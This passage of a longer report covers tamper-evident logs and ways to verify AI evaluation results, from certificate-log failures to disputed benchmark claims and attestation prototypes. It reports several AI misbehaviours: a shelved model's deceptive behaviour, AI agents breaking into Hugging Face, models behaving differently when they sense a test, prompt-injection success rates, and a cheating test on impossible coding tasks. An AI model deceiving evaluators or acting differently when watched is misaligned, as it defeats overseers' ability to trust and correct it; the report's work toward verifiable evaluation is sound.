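Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the company that uses it. Millions of devices contact that address to look up where websites are. Fina said it had made them for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

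All 12 were in the public logs, which accurately recorded what Fina had signed even though it was false. A log of the 1988 district counts would likewise have preserved the altered figures.

Cloudflare did not notice for more than 18 months, although it operates logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), published by Cloudflare, lists three failures. The company's alerts did not cover certificates for numeric addresses, it could not filter the huge number of alerts about its own sites, and it had therefore not switched on alerts for all of them. Cloudflare also mishandled two outside reports before its staff saw a third on a public mailing list.

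Crosby and Wallach had warned that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. The Fina case shows that false entries also go undetected when nobody checks the log, even if the victim has the skill, the tools and a strong interest in finding them.

### Entries that never reach the log

A hash tree can prove that a log contains a certificate, but it can't reveal one that an authority never submitted. Web browsers discourage such omissions by refusing certificates that lack a receipt from a log.

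Most of the software that contacts 1.1.1.1 does not check for receipts, so Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked on devices that trusted Fina. This is why Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Google has since tightened its rules, and according to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Chrome's policy required authorities to log every certificate, including test certificates, by 15 June 2026. But if an authority breaks that rule, someone still has to come across the unlogged certificate.

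An AI developer that logged nine test runs and left out a tenth could likewise pass every inclusion and consistency check.

### Lost and exposed data

A hash can reveal that data is missing but cannot restore it. In September 2022, database failures destroyed parts of Yeti, a group of logs run by DigiCert. The operator of crt.sh, a public search engine for certificates, had not finished copying one of them. In *Yeti CT log database issue*, Stradling (2022) asked DigiCert to restore enough of the log to make the older entries readable, and noted that Google's copy also seemed to be behind. DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* that Chrome would stop relying on the damaged logs.

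A log operator that loses data can also appear to be hiding it. Valsorda's log contains only hashes of people's encryption keys, and the service keeps the keys in a separate database. Valsorda warns that if the service lost a key, nobody could distinguish the loss from a refusal to hand over a malicious key. The service therefore saves each key before adding its hash to the log.

Storing hashes instead of the original data doesn't always keep the data secret. If a log contained the hash of a vote total, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 3,000 and see which one matched. Email addresses are also easy to guess, so Valsorda used a function that requires a secret key held only by the service. Anyone can still verify the result.

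### What has gone wrong in practice

The logs have made it much harder for authorities to hide their mistakes. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, writes that false certificates usually went unnoticed before the logs existed, and that the logs have since led browsers to stop trusting several authorities. Ayer runs a business that depends on the system, but has also spent years documenting its faults.

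In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log had to be retired.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log gave a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
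| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer traced all four cases of inconsistent checkpoints to mistakes, although a reader would expect the same evidence from an operator showing two histories. In 2016 an operator used a log's signing key for a test log as well, in 2017 an operator botched a database recovery, and in 2020 an operator connected a test system to the storage of two real logs. Of the 23 failures, four have unknown causes, and none of the others is attributed to an operator trying to hide a certificate. Ayer suspects that the four unexplained failures came from the delay between giving a receipt and updating the tree.

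The smallest fault affected a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed the root for the log's first 65,569,149 entries and got a different root from the one the operator had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to a single certificate, then tried flipping each bit of its hash until one version produced the signed root. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit. The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root and could not find a certificate that matched the altered hash.

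Web users were unaffected because browsers require receipts from more than one log. This redundancy also means browser makers don't have to decide whether a log's operator was careless or dishonest. After the possible theft of a DigiCert log's signing key in 2020, Chrome retired the log without settling that question. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior".

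The system still depends heavily on Google, which runs some of the logs, monitors the others and decides which logs Chrome will accept. It depended on Google even more until April 2022, when Chrome stopped requiring every certificate to have a receipt from a Google log. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that Chrome no longer needed that rule because it had begun auditing receipts itself in 2021.

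### The current design

The original logs became expensive as the number of certificates grew. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, puts the annual cost of Let's Encrypt's logs at close to seven figures. High costs limit how many organizations are willing to run a log, and slow databases make logs harder for monitors to copy.

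Let's Encrypt therefore announced that it would shut down its original logs at the end of February 2026 and use a newer design that Valsorda had proposed. The new logs store the tree in files called tiles, each containing 256 hashes or certificates. Tiles don't change once they are full, so ordinary web storage can deliver them cheaply. Feisty Duck, a company that publishes a newsletter on internet security, reports that one such log costs about $10,000 a year to run.

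The new logs also add each certificate to the tree before issuing a receipt, so an operator can't issue a receipt and then fail to add the certificate. Ayer estimates that this change, together with simpler storage and better protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted new-style logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the rule that every certificate needed a receipt from an old-style log.

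In summer 2025, a software bug left tiles missing from some of the logs Cloudflare had built on the new design. Valenta (2025) reported in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's monitor had recorded the fault but sent no alert.

Google now wants to make logging part of issuing a certificate. With Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority would sign a single root covering perhaps millions of certificates, and each website would show the browser an inclusion proof. An authority could not issue a certificate without putting it in the tree. The main motive is to save space, because signatures designed to resist quantum computers are much larger than today's, and a short proof can replace several of them.

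This would also have each authority run a log of its own certificates, so the outside parties that countersign the roots would matter more. In May 2026, Clements announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would accept applications for test cosigners from July. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) schedules the first public certificates of this kind for early 2027, with existing log operators going first because they have experience running such a system.

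## Disputed AI results that developers reported themselves

In the best-known disputes over AI test results, critics objected that the developer had tested a different model from the one it released, had used unusually generous settings, or had tested many versions and published only the best score. Nobody alleged that the developer had changed a record after making it, which is what a tamper-evident log detects. Most of these disputes were about a model's capabilities rather than its safety, but a developer could do the same things in a safety evaluation.

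### Meta's Llama 4

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types in a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. If model A has a score of *a* and model B has a score of *b*, the estimated chance that a voter prefers A is:

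1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*) / 400))

A should win about 64% of its votes against B if it leads by 100 points, and about 52% if it leads by 17.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. *Llama 4*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the announcement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, which reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". A news report in the AI Incident Database found in Meta's fine print that the company had sent LMArena a version "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not download.

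Two days after the release, LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the matchups so that people could judge the answers, and promised to tighten its rules. It also tested the downloadable Maverick. Several older models beat it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

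Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". The score of 1417 may well have been accurate, but Meta had not released the model that received it.

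Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later went further, telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had improved its scores by using different models for different benchmarks, or standard tests. Suppose one version of a model scores 90 on conversation and 60 on mathematics, while another scores 70 and 80. If the developer publishes 90 and 80, both scores are true, but no single version achieved both.

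LeCun was leaving to found a start-up, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes an interview that was scathing about Meta's AI operation, so he was not a neutral source. Still, the LMArena episode was already one example of what he described. Maverick was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research institute was tracking at the time, based on an index that combines many tests.

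### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta had tested many more versions on LMArena than the one it announced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 matchups between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about who had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard, a small company called Reka had one, and universities had none. LMArena let these developers withdraw a version without publishing its score.

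Entering several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score can raise a developer's score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a developer enters several copies of a model that deserves a score of 1200. Luck in the voting gives the copies slightly different scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 1190 and 1210. The highest score, which the developer publishes, will probably be above 1200.

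| Copies tested | Highest score, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap was not unusual. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

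How much a developer could gain in practice is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Both could be right only if the versions differ in score much more in the first case. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65, while 50 points from 20 versions requires about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point claim, objecting that the numbers in the original graph had nothing to do with its leaderboard. That seems a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but it doesn't address the experiment with real models.

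LMArena also disputed the share of its data that went to open models, saying it was 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides were mostly using different definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models that developers release for download while keeping other parts private. Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Several of the researchers, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reported the count of 27 private versions when it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

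LMArena answered the central complaint by saying that it publishes scores only for released models, so developers can't simply report their highest test score. This answer disappointed Willison. A developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored best, while the other scores stay hidden. LMArena's rule also evidently had not stopped Meta from advertising the score of an unreleased version of Maverick.

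Choosing between versions can be honest. Developers normally finish with several candidates and have to release one, and the winner may really be better. If voters keep rating it after release, the part of its score that came from luck should shrink. But a reader who sees one score can't tell whether it came from one attempt or 27. The district results that officials allegedly picked for the parties' terminals in 1988 could have misled in the same way, even if every number was correct.

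Testing more versions privately also let developers collect more questions from real users. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the questions with one version and 19.4% with three. When they raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Developers could therefore improve a model's ranking without making it much more useful elsewhere.

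In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to report its lowest score instead of its highest, but choosing among several scores skews the result in the same way. Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena could do this because it runs the tests itself, but no outsider runs them when a developer evaluates its model in-house.

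### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. No other model had solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Two days later, Epoch published the results of its own test, in which the released model solved about 10%.

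Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI emphasized this higher figure, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the company's published results from that month also included a lower one, which matched Epoch's.

Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while answering. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try each problem many times and taking the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right on 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. A single attempt will probably fail, but the most common answer from 100 attempts by the same model will almost certainly be right.

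Epoch thought that OpenAI might also have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organizes its work. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes this explanation and adds that Epoch had used an updated version of FrontierMath. The model may have changed as well. According to Dataconomy, the public version was "tuned for chat/product use" and had less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested in December.

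Chance does not plausibly explain the 15-percentage-point difference between the scores, because the standard error of that difference would be about three points if both tests used about 300 problems. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the difference came from the computing power, the scaffold, the model or the set of problems, because all four differed between the tests.

Another reason for suspicion was that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. This became public only on the day OpenAI announced the record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except a set that Epoch held back. Epoch conceded that it should have communicated this better.

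A developer with the answers could train its model on them. Epoch's result is some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done well in Epoch's test too, at least on the old problems. A better check would compare the model's scores on problems that OpenAI could see and equally difficult ones that OpenAI couldn't.

Despite the lower score, Epoch AI's *o3* ranks the model first among the 107 that the institute was tracking when o3 came out.

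### What re-running a test can settle

Epoch's test showed that someone using the released o3 with ordinary settings in April 2025 should not have counted on it to solve a quarter of FrontierMath. The test could not show whether the December score was true, because Epoch had neither the December model nor its settings. To check that score, somebody would have to run the old version again or read the original transcripts.

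Repeating a test is most useful when the checker has the same model, tasks and settings, and the result doesn't vary much. A large difference then probably means that somebody made a mistake or reported selectively. In the Llama 4 case, LMArena had its own test and could download the released model, so it could show that the public version did worse without deciding whether the 1417 score was wrong.

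Many safety evaluations fail the first condition. Outsiders can't normally get a version of a model without refusal training, such as the one Anthropic used in testing Mythos 5. Developers also retire old models and replace the instructions and filters around current ones, so an outsider who gets a different result a year later may be testing a different system with the same name.

Studies with human participants are even harder to repeat. Suppose researchers ask 60 beginners to plan a laboratory procedure, giving half of them an AI model and the other half only the internet. Twelve of the 30 with the model succeed, as do nine of the 30 without it. A second team recruits 60 new people and finds ten successes in each group. This doesn't refute the first study, because a difference of three people could easily be luck. The second team couldn't use the original participants, since they have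 now practised the task. The original answers, the grading rules and the full list of participants would be much more useful than a second study for checking the first result.

Even without human participants, a small test can give different results each time. In its system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI explained that one of o4-mini's scores for refusing to produce extremist material came from only 30 prompts, of which it refused 28. That is 93%, but with so few prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98%. If an outsider wrote 30 similar prompts and the model refused 25 (83%), the two results would not really conflict.

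Larger tests allow a stricter comparison. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (±0.29 points) of requests that broke its rules. An independent result of 98.6% on the same requests would support this figure, while 95% would need an explanation.

Finally, the checker may not be able to get the tasks or pay for the computing. Epoch could test o3 on FrontierMath because it had the problems, but most researchers could not. Scher and Thiergart also warn that solving access and security would not be enough, because the science of evaluation is too undeveloped to verify many important properties of a model.

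A trustworthy record avoids several of these difficulties. The December transcripts would show what o3 did in December, whatever OpenAI changed later. But a record can't show whether a result was typical, which only more attempts would reveal. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts and the developer's test happens to be one of the successes, the transcript will be accurate but misleading.

### Corrections in system cards

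Developers have published wrong safety figures. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected its numbers for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats when it can't complete a coding task honestly. The changelogs at the front of later Anthropic system cards list more corrections, mostly to results about general ability.

| System card | First version | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | The model trained only on the public training puzzles of a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-1 | It trained on the public test puzzles too |
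| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, a test with images and text | 70.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | One test had a limit of a million tokens (pieces of text) | The test had no limit |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | An outdated version of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group | The findings in the group's latest report |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point on MMMU-Pro hardly matters. The Opus 4.5 correction is more serious, because the card's original graph showed scores on the public test puzzles, which the model had apparently seen in training. Anthropic replaced those scores with results on puzzles that the model had not trained on. The Opus 4.8 correction changed a setting and left the score as it was, but the o3 dispute shows how much a model's computing budget can affect its results.

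Anthropic also reworded a promise in the Opus 4.6 card. The first version said the commitment covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The new version limits it to "all future frontier models", which Anthropic said was the wording of the original commitment. Readers can check this against the older card.

Some outsiders keep their own copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, saved the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 8 July and again on 14 July, with a hash for each version. It counted 251 changed sentences. Most of the changes it describes were to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and it found no apparent change to the safety findings. Such copies give the same protection as a party's carbon copy in a Mexican polling station, but only after the developer has published the card.

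No developer is publicly known to have secretly changed a safety result after publishing it. But comparing published cards can only reveal changes to the cards. If someone altered a transcript or score before publication, outsiders would have no original to compare it with. Anthropic made most of the known corrections, which may only mean that it lists its mistakes more openly than other companies do.

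### When the settings change a safety result

Outside critics of recent system cards have mostly questioned what the results mean rather than whether they are true. Their examples suggest that the choice of test settings affects safety results as much as it affected o3's mathematics score.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. In one outside test of Claude Opus 4.6, these attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time when the model answered normally and 21.7% of the time when it reasoned at length first. Anthropic published this result and said it had not replicated it. The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* draws attention to the result. A developer that reported only the 14.8% rate would understate the risk measured in this test for people who use the longer reasoning.

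Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, examines problems in how Opus 4.8 handled conversations about mental health. According to Anthropic, these occurred mainly when the model ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions given before a user's message. Anthropic reduced the problems on its own chat site by strengthening the site's system prompt. The post accepts this as a legitimate fix but argues that Anthropic should state more clearly that the improvement came from the instructions and not the model. A company that builds a product on Opus 4.8 without similar instructions may still have the original problems.

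The same post discusses a test for social bias. On questions that had a clear answer, successive versions of the model scored 88%, 81% and 72%. Opus 4.8's bias score still stayed close to zero, because when it was wrong it almost always replied that the answer could not be determined. Anthropic published both scores. The bias score alone would have been accurate but would have hidden the decline.

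Developers also have to choose between measurements that disagree. A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic measures how often models realize this. Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than some earlier models did, but a separate measurement with an automated tool called Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic judged the Petri result to be wrong, according to a third LessWrong post, *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic trusted the less flattering measurement, and readers know about this choice only because the company disclosed it.

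### Robinson's resignation and the shelved model

Former employees can sometimes say more about how a company produces its safety reports. David Robinson led the writing of the reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

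Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. One of his examples was a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

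He also described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson doesn't accuse OpenAI of falsifying a result in any of these passages. He would have been well placed to notice if it had, so this is mildly reassuring about the figures in the reports. It's less reassuring about what the reports leave out, because people in a hurry are more likely to skip a test or miss a mistake.

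OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would bring four outside organizations into the company to examine its models and safeguards.

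Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour also came in the week Robinson resigned. The company cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, after its own tests raised safety concerns. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. Moon (2026) writes in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the problems included deceptive behaviour.

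A company that always bent its results towards release would not have done this. The decision is also more persuasive than some other bad news that developers publish about themselves. A month earlier, *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, but it also advertised a powerful product, whereas a finding that a model deceives people has no such appeal to customers.

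Outsiders still can't check the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra. They can't re-run the tests because OpenAI never released the model, and they don't know how close the result was or whether OpenAI released an earlier model despite similar results. System cards usually appear at release, so they mostly describe models that passed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests on models for internal use too, and some of those models may never have a public card. If Jain had not spoken to the Journal, people who relied on system cards might never have learned that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

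## Prototypes for signed and checkable evaluation results

An attestation is a signed statement of which model took which test. It would make a published result better evidence, even when outsiders can't re-run the test, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers have built prototypes that produce attestations for AI evaluations, some using protected hardware and others using mathematical proofs.

### Running a test inside protected hardware

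Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. It also hashes the software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that only the chip holds. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.

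Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a model whose developer won't hand it over, with questions that the auditor won't hand over either. Their system works like this:

1. If the model is too big for the enclave, an enclave first compresses it. It then publishes an attestation that links the hash of the original model to the hash of the smaller one.
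2. The auditor and the developer each check the attestation of a fresh enclave. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted questions and grading code. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall score. It publishes the score with an attestation that links it to the hashes of the model and the test, and the attestation goes into a public log. The enclave then shuts down.
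4. When the developer offers the model to users, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the log. Users get each answer with an attestation that links it to their question, the model and the model's score.

The last step deals with the complaint that the Llama 4 model Meta tested was not the one people could download. With this system, the two models would have had different hashes.

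The design has six security goals. Outsiders should be able to verify which model took the test, which version of the test it took, and which model gave a particular answer. The model and the questions should stay secret. Anyone should be able to rebuild the enclave's software from published code and check its hash. Nothing from one user's session should remain available to the next user.

Schnabl and colleagues assume that attackers may intercept or forge messages and may control the computer, including by copying its memory or rolling it back to an earlier state. They exclude attacks that block the system, so whoever hosts the enclave could switch it off before a bad result came out, as somebody at Mexico's Interior Ministry turned off the party terminals in 1988.

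An attestation also has to cover the score. Schnabl and colleagues write that theirs does, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test. This is probably a slip, but in a real system it would let somebody publish a different score next to a valid signature.

### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, the chip that normally runs AI models. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and compressed it to fit. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: summarizing articles, answering multiple-choice questions, and replying to messages, some of them toxic or written to get around its safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same tests without an enclave, and ran the uncompressed model on a GPU.

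| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The figure they reported, 21.7 times, is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expected a version with protected GPUs to bring the enclave's cost down to about five times that of the GPU.

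The loss of accuracy is also a problem because the design lets a developer offer users the full model while citing the compressed model's score. The attestation from the first step proves that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In a test of dangerous abilities, the compressed model might fail tasks that the full model can do.

Another weakness is that only the overall score leaves the enclave. If the grading code marks successes as failures, the enclave will sign the wrong score, and nobody outside can read the transcripts to find the mistake.

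### A trial with Google's Gemini

Protected hardware has improved a lot since then. Schnabl and colleagues noted that an enclave could not extend across several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer systems that encrypt the links between GPUs as well. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from protecting a GPU at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

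*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported the first trial of a company's secret model on another organization's secret test. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with one NVIDIA GPU on its own cloud service. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test by the benchmarking group MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had been exposed to these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute separately tested the same model with its own secret prompts.

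The trial's main aim was to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training data. But it also gave the model's answers to staff at AVERI, an outside non-profit that works on AI auditing, who decrypted and graded them. They could therefore reread an answer if they doubted a score, which the auditor in *Attestable Audits* could not do.

The trial had several weak points. Each side was supposed to inspect the other's code, except for hidden parts that could use only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to do this, so some code remained uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash.

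The remaining security depended heavily on Google. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model being tested, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The result is still much better than a score produced with no outside involvement. A stricter trial would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier, and would let users confirm that the public Gemini service ran the same model.

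### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A developer can publish a hash of its model, the model's answer to a question, and a proof that the model with that hash produces that answer. A checker doesn't have to trust the developer, the cloud provider or a chip manufacturer.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to whole tests. Their software converts a model into a list of arithmetic constraints, then makes one proof for each answer. The developer can publish all the proofs together, or combine them into a single proof of the overall score that keeps the answers private. Users can later challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested model.

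In 2024 this worked only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters. A language model needs one step for every token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer would have taken about 77 hours unless several machines shared the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

Proving has since become far faster. *Sable* (2026) reports times for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, that work out to roughly 0.02 seconds per token. Sable does not hide the model, but FlashProve, which does, took about as long per parameter on a much larger one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems with a reported comparison, proving was about ten to a thousand times slower than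 running the model normally.

Delays of this size matter much less for a safety evaluation than for a live chatbot, because the developer can save the answers and prove them overnight. The proofs also need a lot of storage. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to a hidden model when publishing it. The system stores at least 32 bytes per parameter, or 32 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

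Checking a random part of the computation takes less computing power. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The developer records every intermediate number that the model calculates and commits to them with a hash tree. The checker picks one of the final numbers at random and recalculates it from the numbers that fed into it. The checker then repeats this with one of those numbers, and so on back to the original question.

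This takes the developer milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments with image classifiers and a Llama model, the check detected every model that behaved very differently. But it reveals some of the model's internal numbers, and a cheat who made only small changes might go undetected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also samples parts of the computation and tested this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but only once.

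None of this yet covers a typical test of hacking ability, in which the model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only that the model's own computation was done correctly. Someone could give the model false command results that make an easy task impossible, and the proof of each answer would still be valid.

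### Fixing the settings in advance

A developer can change a test's settings after seeing a bad result and still produce a valid attestation or proof. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) offers a way to prevent this, designed for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications.

Before scoring begins, the agency hashes the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software. It signs the list of hashes and puts it in a public log. For each application, an enclave then produces a signed bundle containing the score, the time, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, and the model's output. These bundles go into a tamper-evident log too. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the approved rubric on the right file and that nobody changed the score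 afterwards.

The same design would suit AI evaluations. If a developer disliked the first result and changed the model's instructions, the new instructions would not match the hash in the log. A bundle for each run would also give a checker more information than the single score in *Attestable Audits*.

An agency that approves its own settings can still approve bad ones. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also keeps the list of hashes, so an independent body should hold it. Completeness is easier to check for grants than for AI tests. Applicants know they applied and will complain if they never get a score, but no one outside the company is waiting for the result of a test run. Bicakci's design is only a proposal, without any measurements of speed or cost.

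### What evaluation tools do today

Ordinary evaluation tools are far behind these prototypes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what large AI and cloud companies offer, using their documentation from May 2026. Amazon, Google and OpenAI each had a service for testing models, but none signed the results, so anyone relying on a report had to trust whoever passed it on.

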